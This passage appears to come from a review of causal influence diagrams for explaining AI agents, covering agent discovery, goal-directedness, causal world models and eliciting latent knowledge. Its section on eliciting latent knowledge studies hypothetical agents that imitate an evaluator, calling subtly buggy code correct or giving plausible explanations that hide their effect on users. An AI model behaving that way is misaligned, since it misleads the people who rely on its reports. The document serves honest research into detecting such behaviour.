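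The agent's behavior also depends on which action its designers record. If they recorded the action it chose instead of the one it carried out, Q-learning would treat drunken stumbling as part of how the world works and would avoid the whisky. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent keeps a separate value for every state and action and tries each of them infinitely often, so they don't directly cover agents that use large neural networks.

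### Finding the decisions by experiment

If the environment doesn't determine which diagram to draw, we can change the environment and see what the agent does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different consequences. As in a causal game, each variable gets an extra parent that represents its rule. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and checks which other rules change in response.

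Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the squares are icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. We can now change the rules, giving the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

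| Situation | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse always ends up on the right | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| Cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

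The mouse's rule changes when the cheese is moved, but not if the mouse ends up on the right whatever it chooses. The response therefore depends on what the choice can achieve, which makes the choice a decision. The rule also responds to the ice, but not if the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse's position therefore matters only because it affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the cheese is the utility.

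The same test distinguishes the two recommenders that both get 0.44 clicks from political posts. Suppose the political post now stirs only 10 percent of excitable users instead of 60, and we retrain both programs. For the first recommender, clicks on the political post fall to 0.24, so it switches to the plain post. The second still gets 0.44, because its clicks don't depend on users' opinions, so it keeps showing the political post. Only the first had been showing political posts because of their effect on opinion.

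Without retraining, the first recommender might have gone on showing political posts even after they stopped stirring opinions. Kenton and colleagues accept this. By their definition, a policy that no longer learns generally isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. A thermostat likewise won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known it would do that. "It shows political posts to stir opinions" may therefore explain why training produced the policy, even though the trained policy would not respond if the posts lost that effect.

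Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are that every agent chooses optimally after every change, and that the experimenter can make any variable follow any rule and make the agents aware of it. For a trained system, this could mean retraining it for each experiment. The procedure can also fail when two agents have the same utility. For example, it treats a robot and a person as one agent if the robot's utility is the same as the person's.

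### Mistakes that the test can reveal

Kenton and colleagues use the test to correct diagrams that other researchers had drawn. One common design for a learning agent has two parts: a critic that predicts the reward for each action, and an actor that chooses the action with the highest prediction. Together, the two parts choose actions for the reward those actions bring, and the test identifies both as agents. A less detailed diagram can instead treat them as a single agent, which shows the system's incentive to influence the state of the world and the reward. A diagram with only the critic as an agent can seem reasonable, because the critic's objective is to predict accurately. But it makes the system seem to have no such incentive, because the state and the reward don't lie on a path from the critic's prediction to its utility.

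The test would also reveal the flaw in rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from past users' behaviour. An ordinary influence diagram doesn't show this flaw because users' reactions and the predictions are connected through the rules, not the variables. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical tests for incentives only if no rule, except those behind decisions, responds to another.

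They also redraw the diagram for overridden actions. Langlois and Everitt drew an arrow from the override rule to the policy, which could suggest that the agent sees whether it will be overridden before it acts. In the new diagram, the override rule affects which policy the agent learns, but the agent observes only the state when it acts.

### Who decides what counts as the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. They mainly criticize a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system counts as more goal-directed the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming it maximizes some utility.

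Some of their objections concern cases where every action is equally good. If a grid contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese can't do better than one wandering at random. If the grid contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether the mouse wanted to end up there. Rajcic and Søgaard consider these problems fixable. They describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what an agent can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

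They find it harder to say what the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, protein, or relief from hunger. Each of these goals fits the same run, and we can always describe the goal in more detail.

The best reply, suggested by Kenton and colleagues' earlier work, is to change the situation instead of only watching. We can put cheese in the empty grid, or replace the cheese with another source of protein and see whether the mouse still runs to it. These experiments can rule out some descriptions of the goal, but not all. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables we include. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's diagram, the test will label the mouse's position as its utility.

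Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that there is no single correct description of the mouse's goal. But the description isn't a matter of opinion, because two people who choose the same variables and run the same experiments should draw the same diagram. How much detail an explanation needs often depends on the question someone asks. An answer to "Why did it go right?" needs only the cheese, but an answer to "Why did it take the cheddar and leave the brie?" needs a variable for the type of cheese.

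Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that goals become impossible to measure in practice when agents influence each other, because each has to reason about the other's reasoning. This is a serious problem for agents that model each other's beliefs in depth, but less so when each agent's choice depends on only a few others, as in Koller and Milch's road game.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

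The experiments so far show what an agent is trying to achieve, and they can also show what it has learned about the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The agent has to do well without retraining, knowing only what has changed. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

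The proof reconstructs the agent's model from its choices. Suppose the grade predictor isn't given the applicant's school. We tell it that a share m of applicants, chosen at random, will go to East, and that the rest will get low grades whatever happens. If the predictor has learned that 80 percent of East students get high grades, it assigns a high grade probability 0.8m. It will start predicting high grades once m is above 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If we know only that it switches at 62.5 percent, we can calculate the 80 percent as 0.5/0.625.

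We can then send a share m of students to West and give the rest high grades. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.2m + (1 − m) to a high grade, so it switches to predicting low grades when m passes 62.5 percent. From that switching point we can infer that 20 percent of West students get high grades. Since the share of high grades differs between the two schools, we can also infer an arrow from school to grade.

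Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments, asking enough questions of this kind recovers the whole graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions need finely balanced numbers, as when a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss some weak arrows. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to adapt well.

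The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the utility by changing the environment. It therefore applies to the grade predictor but not to most MDPs or to the recommender, whose posts change users' opinions. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. Judging by its title, a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, provides such an extension. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites it.

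The theorem shows that the agent's choices under all the changes, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. It doesn't show that we could find a diagram by inspecting a neural network. Reconstructing the whole model would require knowing the agent's response to every possible mixture of changes, including changes to variables it can't see. An agent that can handle only some of these changes may have learned only part of the model.

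Some evidence suggests that networks form internal models. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. The researchers could search for this representation because they knew what an Othello board looks like, but someone explaining an unfamiliar system may not know which variables to look for.

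### Why asking the agent may not be enough

A simpler way to learn an agent's beliefs would be to train it to answer questions about them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines when this could fail. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model. The two coincide for a capable agent with enough information, so rewarding true answers may seem sufficient.

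People can reward only the answers they can check. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's feedback on 1,000 short pieces of code, all of which the engineer judges accurately. Training could produce an agent that reports what it believes about the code or one that predicts what the engineer would say, and either would get all 1,000 right. If they later see 100 pieces of code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first agent will report the bugs and the second will say the code is correct.

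The main theorem applies to any training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because both agents would get them right too. A second theorem covers training in which the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that performs optimally under all changes will then imitate the evaluator, because honest answers would sometimes lose reward.

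"Impossibility" in the title means that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. The main theorem doesn't show that such training usually produces a dishonest agent. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents by other means, such as examining their internal workings, and the paper suggests research in this direction.

For simplicity, the paper assumes that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true environment, that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. Real systems could be harder to question, since an agent might divide the world into variables that have no names in our language.

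The theorem also matters for Richens and Everitt's reconstruction, which assumes that we know the agent's utility. An honest agent and an imitator make the same choices until the code with subtle bugs appears, so we can't infer from those earlier choices whether the agent's utility depends on the code or on the engineer's opinion. An explanation of the agent's answers would have to include the engineer only in the second case.

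For the same reason, an agent's explanation of its own decisions is weak evidence for a diagram. If people rewarded the recommender for explanations that seemed right to them, it could learn to say "because you like politics" and never mention that users' opinions were becoming more stirred up.

### Deciding which variables have value

People who build a diagram by hand have to decide which variables matter for their own sake. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* proposes a rule for this based on causal structure. It defines the value of x given y as the value that x adds once we already have y:

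u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Once we know a variable's direct effects, its own added value shouldn't depend on anything else, except possibly its causes. This rule mirrors the usual one for probabilities, in which knowing a variable's direct causes makes everything except its effects irrelevant to its probability.

In the paper's example, a doctor considers giving a patient an antibiotic, which can relieve symptoms but also cause an adverse reaction. Some patients have a risk factor that makes a reaction more likely. Once we know whether the patient's symptoms improved and whether they had a reaction, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of having given the antibiotic.

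Suppose, with invented numbers, that relief is worth 10 and happens 80 percent of the time, and that a reaction is worth −30. If 2 percent of patients without the risk factor have a reaction, the antibiotic is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4 to them. If 40 percent of patients with the risk factor have one, it is worth 8 − 12 = −4 to them. The risk factor has to be in the diagram because it determines who should get the antibiotic, but it doesn't need its own value node because it affects the outcome's value only through the reaction.

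The rule works only if the diagram includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. For example, someone might value orange juice and a medicine independently, then learn that together they cause a nasty side effect, which then has to go into the diagram. This requirement is in addition to the existing one that a structural causal influence model include common causes.

The rule concerns what a rational decision-maker should value, so it can help people design an objective or check one for gaps. It can't show what a trained agent values. If training rewarded a medical program for each prescription, prescribing would have value for the program whether or not patients got better.

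### Learning the graph when intentions are hidden

Madumal and colleagues drew their graph for StarCraft II by hand, but we can also try to learn a graph from records of what agents do. This is harder when several agents act on shared plans that the records don't show, because a program may wrongly identify one agent's action as the cause of another's, as with the cars that stopped at an unrecorded red light.

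*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes recording agents while they sometimes act at random. Each agent follows its usual policy with probability 1 − σ and chooses a random action with probability σ. Suppose two robots always push a door at the same time when they want to go through, but only robot A's push opens it. Without random actions, A's push and B's push predict the opening equally well. If σ is 0.2 and half of the random actions are pushes, each robot fails to push 10 percent of the time. In 1,000 attempts, each robot will push alone about 90 times, and the door will open only when that robot is A, which is enough to tell whose push opens it.

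Ghosh proves that this kind of data is enough to identify the effects of actions if hidden intentions influence the next state only through the agents' actions, and if every effect takes at least one time step. The method can then ignore all correlations within a single step. If one robot's push instantly moved the other, the method would discard a real effect.

Ghosh tested the approach on three coordination tasks with two to four agents, and reports that errors in the learned graphs fell steadily as randomness (σ) increased. Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs went with better predictions only because more randomness improved both. A model without a graph predicted equally well from the same data. However, the graph helped when agents could see only part of the situation or the layout was new, and a wrong graph was worse than none. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that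 the graph behind an explanation is correct.

Random actions may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for cars in real traffic. The method is also designed to learn how the environment works, so it treats intentions as a source of error to remove. The resulting graph can explain why the door opened, but not why the robots wanted to go through it.

AI agents can also help people build graphs. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) recommends using agents to examine data, choose an algorithm and interpret the result, but not to supply causal evidence. An agent's suggestion should never directly become an arrow, and the software should keep it separate from the user's choices and the algorithm's output. For example, if a language model suggests that political posts affect people's opinions, the researcher can add a variable for opinion and collect data on it, but should draw the arrow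 only if the data and the stated assumptions support it.
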